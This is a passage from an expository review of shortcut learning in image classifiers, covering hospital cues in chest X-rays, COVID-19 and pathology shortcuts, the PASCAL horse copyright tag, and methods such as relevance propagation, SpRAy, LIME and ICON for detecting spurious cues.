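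Other methods still take their counterexamples from the validation set. In *HSFM*, Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026) pick the validation images with the highest loss in each class. They then adjust the stored features of some training images until a last layer trained on the adjusted features does better on those validation images. Li and colleagues also use validation images to learn which features to remove. Neither method needs group labels for this, but half of the Waterbirds validation images have the wrong background. Both methods would have much less to learn from with only two validation images per group.

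Garg and colleagues keep the inferred groups as part of the classifier. Their *neural classification tree* splits each class into images that the network got right and images that it got wrong, gives each part its own output, and trains again. They compared it with other methods on ISIC. These are the AUCs on test images without patches:

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.922 |
| JTT | 0.862 |
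| GEORGE (clusters the network's features) | 0.912 |
| DFR | 0.922 |
| Group DRO | 0.923 |
| ExMap (clusters saliency maps) | 0.923 |
| Neural classification tree | 0.924 |

The tree detected the patches, since it sent 99.7% of the benign images with a patch to the same output. But it improved on standard training by only 0.002, well within the variation between runs. JTT did worse than no repair, perhaps because many of the ISIC lesions that the first network misclassified are simply hard to classify.

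As with the earlier ISIC repairs, these AUCs cannot reveal whether any of the methods would stop a patch from concealing a melanoma.

### When standard training does as well

Specialised methods have also failed to show an advantage in cases other than ISIC. Delzer and Bender cite five benchmark studies from 2021 to 2024 that often report mixed results, and say that standard training sometimes matched or beat the leading repair methods.

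Idrissi and colleagues needed group labels to tune standard training to 85.5% on Waterbirds, so "well-tuned" standard training can depend on the same information as a repair. This result is good evidence that a complicated training method adds little once group labels are available, but it doesn't help a developer who has two counterexamples or no group labels.

How well a repair method works also depends on the kind of shift between training and test images. In Waterbirds, the test images contain the same types of background as the training images but in different proportions, and reweighting the training groups addresses that change. If the test images come from a new hospital with a different scanner, the relevant difference may not appear in any training group, so there is no particular reason to expect group DRO to beat standard training. This may be part of why the best method on Waterbirds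 was the second-worst on NICO++.

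## Chest X-rays and tissue slides: reading the hospital instead of the disease

A chest X-ray contains many clues to which hospital it came from. Hospitals use different scanners, compress their images differently, and put their own style of marker in the corner to tell left from right. They also differ in how many of their patients are ill, so recognising the hospital can help a network predict the diagnosis.

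### Pneumonia rates at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether pneumonia detectors still work outside the hospital that supplied their training images. They used 112,120 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a patient care network in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 1.2% at NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana.

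Part of this difference is real. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while the Indiana patients were all outpatients. But the labels also differ, because the Mount Sinai labels counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility.

The team trained the same convolutional network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images, and on both. The AUCs were:

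| Training images | Test: NIH | Test: Mount Sinai | Test: both together | Test: Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The last row looks odd. The network scores 0.733 on one part of the test set and 0.805 on the other, but 0.931 on the two together. This is possible because the combined AUC also compares images from different hospitals, and there the hospital gives the answer away. In the full data, 91.5% of the pneumonia images come from Mount Sinai and 79.9% of the others come from NIH. As a test for pneumonia, "taken at Mount Sinai" therefore has an AUC of

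$$\frac{0.915 + 0.799}{2} \approx 0.86.$$

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on the test images for a rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks patients by hospital alone.

Now suppose a network ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and looks at the lungs only to order images from the same hospital. If one image with pneumonia and one without are drawn at random, there is a 73.1% chance that the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, and the network always ranks such a pair correctly. Both come from Mount Sinai in 18.4% of pairs and from NIH in 6.8%. In the remaining 1.7% the hospitals are the wrong way round, and the network always fails. Its AUC would be

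$$0.731 + 0.184 \times 0.805 + 0.068 \times 0.733 \approx 0.93,$$

which is almost exactly the reported figure. This doesn't prove that the network works this way, but the high score is no evidence that it finds pneumonia any better than the single-hospital networks do. Within each hospital, training on both sources changed the AUC by less than 0.02.

The team trained a network to recognise the hospital, and it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. The metal markers in the corners were especially informative, but cropping them out would not have solved the problem. When the team divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

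Training and using a model at a single hospital does not remove the cue either. Another network correctly identified whether each of the 6,254 portable test images from Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. The pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the inpatient wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. The team only later discovered that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours.

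To isolate the effect of the disease rates, Zech and colleagues drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were split:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
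| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the two hospitals' pneumonia rates differed in the training data, the better the networks did on new images from those hospitals and the worse they did on images from Indiana. The improvement is well established, but the decline is less certain because the Indiana set contains only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals are wide. Equal rates gave the highest score in Indiana but the lowest internal score, so a developer who chose the training data by an internal test would have rejected the mixture that generalized best.

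### Collapsed lungs and the tubes that treat them

In a pneumothorax, air gets between the lung and the chest wall and the lung collapses. Doctors often treat this by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray, and a patient normally gets one only after diagnosis.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a network trained on the NIH images. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The NIH labels don't record drains, so he labelled them in the test set. The overall AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

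About 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a chest drain, so the overall score mostly reflects patients whose doctors had already diagnosed them. The network does worst on untreated patients, who most need a warning because a pneumothorax can be fatal if it isn't treated and is usually harmless once it is.

These figures don't quite fit together. If the team had compared both groups of cases with the same healthy images, the overall AUC would have to be

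$$0.80 \times 0.94 + 0.20 \times 0.77 \approx 0.91,$$

not 0.87. They may have split the images without pneumothorax by drain as well, which would make the three AUCs answer slightly different questions.

The gap of 0.17 also doesn't measure how much the network relies on the drain, because collapses with and without drains can differ in size. Doctors are more likely to drain a large collapse, which is easier to see, although a drained lung may have partly re-expanded. Erasing drains from X-rays, or adding them, would measure the network's reliance directly, as painting out the patches did for the skin images.

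Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term *hidden stratification* for unlabelled subgroups on which a model may do much worse than average. Some of these subgroups don't involve a spurious feature. A hip fracture detector had a sensitivity of 0.981 overall but only 0.900 on subtle fractures, probably because they are hard to see. More examples or sharper images would help in such cases, but removing a cue would not.

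The team also tried to find the subgroups automatically by clustering the network's internal features for images of the same class. For pneumothorax, drains appeared in 84% of the images in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error cluster. On bone X-rays, the same method failed to separate images with metal implants from the rest, although the network's AUC was clearly higher on the images with implants. Clustering can save a radiologist some work, but it can also miss subgroups.

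### COVID-19 images from separate sources

In 2020, developers who wanted to detect COVID-19 from X-rays had few positive images, and many took their negative ones from older collections. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). Their 408 positive images came from a public collection of figures from scientific papers and other online sources. Their negative images were the NIH X-rays, which date from 1992 to 2015.

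Sorting these images by label and source leaves two of the four groups empty, because every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from the other. In the skin data only one group was empty, so the patches alone could not separate the classes. Here, a classifier can reach perfect accuracy just by recognising the source. Group DRO cannot help without images from every group. DeGrave and colleagues point out that removing all information about the source doesn't work either, because the source and the diagnosis are perfectly correlated.

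Their networks did well on held-out images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region in Spain. The team then trained on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative cases came from the same region. These networks also did well on held-out images from their own dataset and poorly on the first one. The Spanish negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

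The drop in performance might have other causes, such as the published figures showing unusually obvious cases of COVID-19, which would be easier to classify than the Spanish ones. The team therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease. The gap remained, as it did with simpler networks.

Saliency maps often highlighted the left-right markers, so the team swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. In the positive image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280. In the negative image, they rose by a factor of about a million. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size, none had a larger effect in the first image and four did in the second. The marker strongly influenced the output, but this is only one pair of images, and a large change in the odds doesn't always change the answer when a network is very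 confident to begin with.

The networks may also have learned real signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained image generators to turn negative X-rays into positive ones and vice versa. The generators changed the markers and the image borders, but they also made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) later searched four COVID-19 collections for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found them in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, but not in the other three, which medical professionals had curated. DeGrave and colleagues took their Spanish positives from one of those three and their negatives from another collection. The results don't conflict, because two collections can differ from each other even if each is sound on its own.

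### Biomarkers in tissue slides

Pathologists diagnose cancer by looking at thin, stained slices of tissue under a microscope. To choose a treatment, doctors often also need to know the tumour's *biomarkers*, such as mutations in particular genes, which normally requires a separate laboratory test. Many developers have trained networks to predict biomarkers directly from the slides.

A study by Dawood, Branson and colleagues, published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in March 2026, questions what these networks have learned. According to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology*, the researchers examined more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers. Their main example is the gene BRAF. In colorectal cancer, BRAF mutations often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), a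 build-up of errors in repetitive stretches of DNA. A network may therefore predict a BRAF mutation from tissue typical of MSI.

Some invented numbers show how well this can work. Suppose 150 of 1,000 tumours have MSI, and 60 of these also have a BRAF mutation. Of the 850 without MSI, 40 have the mutation. A network that recognises MSI perfectly but knows nothing about BRAF would flag all 150 tumours with MSI. Its sensitivity is 60 out of 100 and its specificity is 810 out of 900, so its AUC is

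$$\frac{0.60 + 0.90}{2} = 0.75.$$

Within each group, however, whether tumours with MSI or tumours without it, the network gives every tumour the same score, so its AUC is 0.5. Testing the groups separately therefore shows that the network cannot detect BRAF mutations. The table of pneumonia results shows a similar pattern, with a much lower AUC within each hospital than for both together.

The university reports that the real networks' accuracy fell substantially within subgroups such as tumours with MSI or high-grade breast cancers. Some of that fall could occur without any shortcut, because tumours within a subgroup may look more alike and be harder to tell apart. The accuracy within subgroups is the better estimate of how well a network detects the biomarker itself.

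The distinction affects treatment. The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* quotes the researchers' warning that confusing MSI with BRAF "would misguide treatment selection". In the invented example, 90 of the 150 flagged patients don't have the mutation, and 40 patients who do have it aren't flagged.

The researchers also compared the networks with *tumour grade*, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tissue looks. For certain biomarkers, grade alone reached an accuracy of around 75%, against just over 80% for the networks. Like ranking X-rays by hospital, this is a simple baseline for judging a network's score, and it shows that information already in the patient's file was nearly as accurate as the networks.

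*Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers* (2026), a review of 110 studies, concludes that slides do contain molecular information. A network that recognises MSI is an example. The dispute is about which biomarker a network has detected, which an overall score cannot show.

### When the cue is medically real

Rulers and ink in skin images, or markers on X-rays, have no biological link to disease. It is less obvious that a network should ignore microsatellite instability (MSI) or signs that a patient was ill enough to need a portable scanner, because both are biologically linked to disease.

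The argument for using them starts from the fact that they are informative. At Mount Sinai, the odds of pneumonia for a patient on an inpatient ward were

$$\frac{0.411/0.589}{0.328/0.672} \approx 1.4$$

times those for a patient in the emergency department. A doctor would take this into account, and Zech and colleagues themselves note that an X-ray alone is not enough to diagnose pneumonia. If a hospital uses a network only on its own patients and keeps checking the results, ignoring the ward makes the predictions worse. Similarly, a network that guesses BRAF status from MSI could help decide which samples to send to the laboratory first. The Warwick researchers accept uses like triage and screening, as long as the network doesn't replace the molecular test.

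One problem with this argument is that the doctor usually knows which ward the patient is on. If the network has already raised the odds by a factor of 1.4 and the doctor raises them again for the same reason, the odds end up about 2 times as high instead of 1.4 times as high. The network also infers the ward from the scanner, so the inference could become wrong without anyone noticing when the hospital buys new equipment. Entering the ward as a separate input avoids both problems, because doctors can see how it affects the result and the hospital can update it.

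The chest drain raises a harder objection. Doctors use drains everywhere, so the correlation may hold at every hospital and would then hardly count as spurious under the stability definition. But a network that relies on the drain is of little use in an emergency department, where patients with a collapsed lung don't have one yet. Zech and colleagues warn that models using cues from common medical practice may generalise well and still have limited clinical value. The intention definition gives a more sensible answer here, because the network is meant to find patients who need treatment.

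Cues based on real biology can also work in one population and fail in another. SciTechDaily describes a December 2025 study in which researchers led by Harvard Medical School tested four pathology models on 20 cancer types. Accuracy differed by race, gender or age in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks, partly because the models seemed to use mutations in cancer genes as shortcuts, which failed in groups where those mutations were less common. A further training step that taught the models to focus on differences between cancers reduced the disparities by about 88%. This suggests that the models did not need much of the demographic information, at least on the study's data.

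### Is one outside hospital enough?

Developers often test a medical model on images from one hospital that played no part in training. In the pneumonia study, the result depended on which hospital was used. The networks trained at NIH and Mount Sinai each did significantly worse at the other's hospital, but neither did significantly worse in Indiana. Someone who tested only in Indiana would have concluded that both networks generalise. But the Indiana test had only 39 pneumonia cases, so it could easily have missed a moderate drop. The Mount Sinai network's AUC was 0.046 lower in Indiana than at Mount Sinai, and the confidence interval for the Indiana AUC ran from 0.674 to 0.838.

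External testing also does not reveal shortcuts that work at both the original and new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, at both. If either is related to COVID-19 in both datasets, it will raise the external score too. They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease. The loss of half the performance in external testing supports this, but "a minority" is an inference because nobody measured how much of the remaining half came from shortcuts.

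Average accuracy can hide a model's failures even when it is tested on many outside images. Across many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on familiar data also tend to be more accurate on new data, which people often take as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, show that this pattern can result from averaging over very different images. According to MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, they trained thousands of models and looked for outside images that the most accurate ones got wrong. They treated images that are simply difficult separately, to avoid mistaking that difficulty for the effect of a spurious correlation. In the remaining subsets, higher accuracy on familiar data no longer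 went with higher accuracy on new data.

So testing at a second and third hospital helps, but each test also needs separate results for the relevant subgroups, such as patients without a drain. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the subgroups where medical models fail often don't match the information developers have on record, as with the missing drain labels. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* that an outside test also doesn't show where in the image the cue is. They compare saliency maps from the model under test with maps from two others, one trained to recognise a suspected attribute and one trained on data balanced for it. Regions that appear in the maps of the tested model and the attribute model, but not the balanced model, are candidates for a shortcut, although someone still has to suspect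 the attribute first.

Many newer medical systems start from *foundation models*, large, broadly pretrained networks that developers adapt to many tasks. These often use vision transformers, a different design that still seems to focus on corner markers. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) looked for attention heads, the components that determine which parts of an image a transformer combines, that focused on annotations in the corners of 200 chest X-rays. It found one in each of three transformers, and these heads favoured the corners in 62%, 88% and, in the largest transformer, 80% of the images. In 200 NIH images, the head from the first transformer did so in 79%. Attention to a corner doesn't prove that the diagnosis depends on it, since later layers may not use the head's output. Swapping the markers, as DeGrave and colleagues did, would test that directly.

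## The horse classifier that read a copyright tag: finding unknown cues

In most of the tests so far, someone already suspected a particular cue, such as a patch, a ruler or a hospital's marker. The best-known case of a cue that nobody suspected comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. Some of its horse pictures carry a small copyright tag, and one classifier had learned to recognise horses by the tag.

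### A suspiciously good score on horses

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on the 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC. One was a *Fisher vector* classifier, a design from before deep learning became dominant. It measures the directions of edges in many small patches of a picture, summarises them as a long list of numbers, and passes the list to a linear classifier. The other was a neural network that was trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and then on PASCAL pictures.

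Their scores are average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks pictures that contain the object above those that don't:

| Category | Fisher vector | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Cat | 59.9% | 81.1% |
| Cow | 47.6% | 61.1% |
| Sheep | 49.6% | 74.0% |
| Dog | 42.3% | 76.2% |
| Average of all 20 | 60.0% | 72.1% |

The Fisher vector classifier is at least 13 points behind on the other four-legged animals but only about one point behind on horses. That looks suspicious in hindsight, but the two classifiers also score about the same on chairs and sofas, so no one would have found the tag from the table alone.

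The researchers found the cue by looking at saliency maps. For horse pictures, the network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while some of the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where pictures from one online collection of horse photographs had a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures in both the training and test sets have the tag, so using it raised the classifier's score on the standard test.

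When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. These are individual examples, but the classifier also detected a considerably larger share of the horses in test pictures with a tag than in those without.

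The tag can't account for the whole score, because four fifths of the horse pictures don't have it. Many of those come from riding competitions, where the classifier relied on the hurdles. The classifier also recognised boats mainly by the water below them, and labelled a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane.

Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest several reasons why only one classifier learned the tag. The Fisher vector classifier summarizes different parts of the picture separately, so a tag that always appears near the same corner gets its own set of numbers. PASCAL is also small, and the network had already seen related animals, such as zebras, in ImageNet. The two classifiers differ in all these respects, so comparing them can't show which mattered most.

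### How relevance propagation works

The saliency maps came from *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP). Unlike an input gradient, LRP divides the score itself among the pixels, working backwards through the model one layer at a time. If unit $i$ contributes $z_{ij}$ to unit $j$ in the next layer, its relevance is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}}\, R_j.$$

Each unit passes its relevance back to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. Suppose the score for "horse" is 10, and two units in the layer below contributed 8 and 2. The first unit got three quarters of its input from the tag and one quarter from the animal, while the second got all of its input from the animal. The tag then receives a relevance of 6 and the animal receives $2 + 2 = 4$, which again add up to 10.

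The simple formula becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit receives 3 from one input and −2.9 from another, the inputs get 30 and −29 times the unit's relevance. Researchers use variants that add a small number to the denominator or treat positive and negative contributions separately. The choice of variant affects how much negative evidence a relevance map shows and how concentrated the map is, so a model doesn't have one definitive map.

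### Sorting many maps at once

Finding the tag by eye was feasible because it was common. If a cue appears in a share $q$ of the pictures, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen maps include at least one with the cue is

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

Among the maps for ten horse pictures, there is an 89% chance that at least one comes from a picture with the copyright tag. For a cue that appears in 1% of the pictures, the chance with ten maps is less than 10%, and reaching 95% takes about 300 maps. The viewer also has to notice the cue.

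Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy), which sorts the maps before anyone looks at them. It computes a relevance map for every picture in a class, shrinks the maps to a coarse grid of 20 by 20 cells, and links each map to the ones most similar to it. To estimate how many clusters these links form, it uses the matrix

$$L = D - W,$$

where $W$ records the strength of each link and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each map's total link strength. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of completely separate clusters. For example, four maps linked in two separate pairs give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2. With a weak link of strength 0.1 between the pairs, they become about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. The large jump after the second value still indicates two clusters, although they are no longer completely separate. A person then looks at examples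 from each cluster to work out what the pictures have in common.

SpRAy found four strategies in the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps. One relied on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles. The other two relied on the copyright tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures. Clustering the photographs or the network's maps did not separate out the tagged photographs. The tag takes up few pixels, so it stands out only in the maps of a classifier that uses it.

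The researchers already knew about the tag, so SpRAy had only rediscovered it. Its finding in the neural network, which had seemed the sounder of the two classifiers, is a better test. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had filled in the missing edges by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane pictures, this usually produced plain blue strips, and the network had learned to use them. Nobody had noticed this when checking maps for all 20 categories by hand. Changing how the edges were filled strongly affected the network's output.

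SpRAy compares maps by where the relevance lies, which is why the same tag ended up in two clusters. A small cue that can appear anywhere in the picture may not form a cluster. A cue will not form a separate cluster either if the model uses it in the same way in every picture of a class, though it should then be obvious in the average map. Delzer and Bender found that very small groups are also a problem. Someone still has to recognise that a cluster is suspicious. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) addresses the same problem in datasets with millions of images, too many to inspect by hand.

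### The wolves in the snow were a planted example

Another famous classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately built this bad classifier to see whether people would notice what was wrong with it. People often retell the example as an accidental discovery, and Lapuschkin and colleagues mention it alongside the horse tag without saying that it was deliberate.

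"Why Should I Trust You?" (Ribeiro et al., 2016) describes a logistic regression trained to tell wolves from huskies using features from a pretrained network. The 20 training pictures were chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

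The participants were graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. They first saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. The two mistakes were on pictures of a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked. They then saw the same pictures with explanations from *LIME*, the method the paper introduces, and answered the same questions again. LIME hides different combinations of image segments, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple linear model to estimate which segments mattered most.

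| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

That is a large change, but nearly half the students had thought of snow before seeing any explanation. No comparison group saw the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the change could come from a second look. Snow is also a large, familiar cue, visible in many of the ten pictures. The experiment therefore supports using explanations to confirm a cue that is easy to see, but it doesn't show that they would help someone find a rare or subtle one.

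### Testing explanations when the cue is unknown

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested that harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of ten dog breeds, and added one of three cues to a single class in the training images: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background.

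To check whether a network had learned the cue, they added the cue to images the network had assigned to other classes and measured how often its answer changed to the cue's class. They called a network spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue and class. They therefore knew which networks relied on the cue before they computed any explanations.

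They then compared saliency maps with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. A similarity of 1 means that two maps are identical. These are the results for images with a hospital tag:

| Task and network | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, spurious | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays, normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
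| Dog breeds, spurious | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breeds, normal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The maps highlight the tag whether or not the network relies on it, and for dogs the input gradient matches the ideal map slightly better for the normal network than for the spurious one. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence on its own that the network relies on it. Removing the tag or pasting it in, as the horse study did, is a more direct test. None of the four methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background, even though the researchers knew what to look for.

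If users don't suspect the cue, they may look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared the maps of the spurious and normal networks on such images. For hand X-rays, the similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. They conclude that the maps give no sign of the tag. But on their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, so for three of the methods the two networks' maps differed quite a lot. That difference may not help a user, who usually has no second network for comparison. Two normal networks might also produce different maps, so their similarity would be a useful baseline.

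*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure of how well explanations detect unknown cues, which allows comparison across types of explanation, and argues that some explanations may be effective after all. Both papers could be right if the maps contain information that a calculation can detect but a person can't.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested explanations that don't use saliency maps. One method, TCAV, measures how sensitive a class's score is to a concept the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but the scores for ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist, did not reveal a problem. Another method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. It returns training images with the tag if the user asks about an image with the tag, so the user has to pick the right image first.

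They then asked 200 people to decide whether a dog breed classifier was ready for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half the participants had trained a model before. Some were told about possible spurious cues and others were not. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal, not told | Spurious, not told | Normal, told | Spurious, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
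| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who knew about possible cues and saw TCAV scores gave the spurious classifier a median rating below the midpoint. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective if people don't know about the cue. The second column is a little more encouraging. Without a warning, people who saw explanations rated the spurious classifier 3 instead of 4, and with SmoothGrad and TCAV they rated the normal one higher. The explanations may have made people doubtful without telling them enough to reject the classifier. But medians on a five-point scale are crude. In the last row, people who were warned but saw no explanation rated the spurious classifier above the normal one.

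The results are easier to reconcile with the horse and husky cases given that the tag and the snow were visible in many of the pictures people examined. Explanations are much less useful if the cue is rare, subtle or missing from those pictures.

### Cues that lie on the object

A saliency map shows only location, so it can look right even if a network identifies dogs by the colour of their fur. Background blur is also hard to detect with a saliency map because it is spread over much of the image.

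Penzel and Denzler avoid both problems by editing a property of the image instead of highlighting a region. An image generator that follows text instructions changes the property gradually, and they record the network's output at each step. To test the method, they trained one network on ordinary pictures of cats and dogs, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. The network trained on dark cats and light dogs was 93.9% accurate on test pictures with the same colours and 45.8% accurate when the colours were reversed.

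In their main example, darkening a dog's fur changed the predictions of both biased networks but not that of the ordinary one. But the average change per step was nearly the same for all three, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the ordinary one. Someone who looked only at this score could have concluded that the ordinary network relied on fur colour just as much. Like other counterfactual methods, this one also needs a clean edit and a cue that someone already suspects.

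### Auditing a list of concepts together

A network's internal layers often contain information that the network doesn't use for its answer. The usual auditing tools can confuse this with information the network does use, because they test whether a concept is recognisable from a layer, one concept at a time. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the variation in a layer among all the listed concepts and the diagnosis together. When concepts overlap, ICON assigns the shared variation to the strongest contributor.

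Suppose a network works as intended, so its output follows the diagnosis, and an artefact has a correlation of 0.9 with melanoma in the images used for the audit. On its own, the artefact seems to explain $0.9^2 = 81\%$ of the variation in the output. After controlling for the diagnosis, it explains none.

Rane and colleagues tested this on ISIC 2019 by training ten networks with an artificial microscope-lens artefact added to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images. As that percentage rose, the artefact's share of the importance ICON assigned in the output layer grew from about 0% to 43%. They also audited a network trained without the artefact, using images in which the artefact's correlation with melanoma was as high as 0.94. ICON assigned the artefact less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, while a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to detect the concept from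 a layer, assigned it up to 12%.

Comparing layers helps explain why probes can mislead. The early layers of both the clean and the affected network represented the artefact, since it was visible in the images. It disappeared from the later layers of the clean network but remained through to the output in the affected one.

ICON doesn't need a saliency map, so it could in principle test for blur or a colour cast if someone has labelled the images for those properties. Unlike an audit of the data before training, it measures what a particular network represents. It also reports how much variation the listed concepts leave unexplained. A large remainder might come from an unknown shortcut, a genuine sign of disease, or a listed concept that the network represents in a way that a linear method can't capture. A large remainder therefore suggests that the list may be incomplete, but ICON can't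 identify what is missing.

Overlapping concepts could still hide the real cue if two artefacts usually occur together, the network uses the weaker one, and the shared part is assigned to the stronger one. The main test of whether ICON detects a learned shortcut used audit images in which only 10% of the melanomas had the artefact. It therefore doesn't show how well ICON would detect a shortcut that almost always accompanies the diagnosis in the audit images, as is common in medical data.

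### Finding several shortcuts by their location

Achara and colleagues look for cues that appear in different places in different images. They build on the method described for X-rays, which compares the saliency maps of the tested network, an attribute network and a balanced network. An earlier version of the method combined the results across the whole dataset, which could hide a cue that affects only some images.

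The new method divides each map into a grid and ranks the cells by importance. Let $u$, $v$ and $w$ be the ranks for the tested, attribute and balanced networks. The method removes from $u$ and $v$ whatever a linear regression can predict from $w$, and correlates what remains:

$$\rho_{\text{shortcut}} = \operatorname{corr}\big(r_{u|w},\, r_{v|w}\big).$$

A high value means the tested network and the attribute network share a pattern that the balanced network lacks. The method then calculates how much each cell contributes to this correlation, does the same for the pattern shared with the balanced network, and clusters the images by the two resulting maps.

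Achara and colleagues applied this method to five datasets, including Waterbirds and ISIC 2019, and found groups of images with different spatial patterns and error rates. Some groups contained a large share of a network's errors, so a developer could inspect those images first. Weakening the features in the shortcut regions and strengthening those in the task regions generally reduced performance gaps between subgroups, without retraining.

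The method can find cues in unexpected locations, but someone still has to suspect the attribute. Cues that overlap the object are also hard to find. If the balanced network uses a dog's body for its shape and the tested network uses it for its colour, the regression may remove the region where the shortcut lies. A colour cast over the whole image may leave no cell more important than another. A cell can also contribute to the shortcut pattern because it ranked lower than expected for both networks, so a bright cell on the map is not always one that the network relied on.

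## ImageNet and vision-language models: whether scale removes the problem

The standard version of ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 categories, and many of the networks described so far were pretrained on it. Nobody deliberately added spurious cues to it, and it shows most objects in a variety of settings. Vision-language models learn from millions or billions of captioned web images, which vary even more. If larger models and broader data made spurious features harmless, developers wouldn't have to find and remove them one at a time.

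### Objects on other backgrounds

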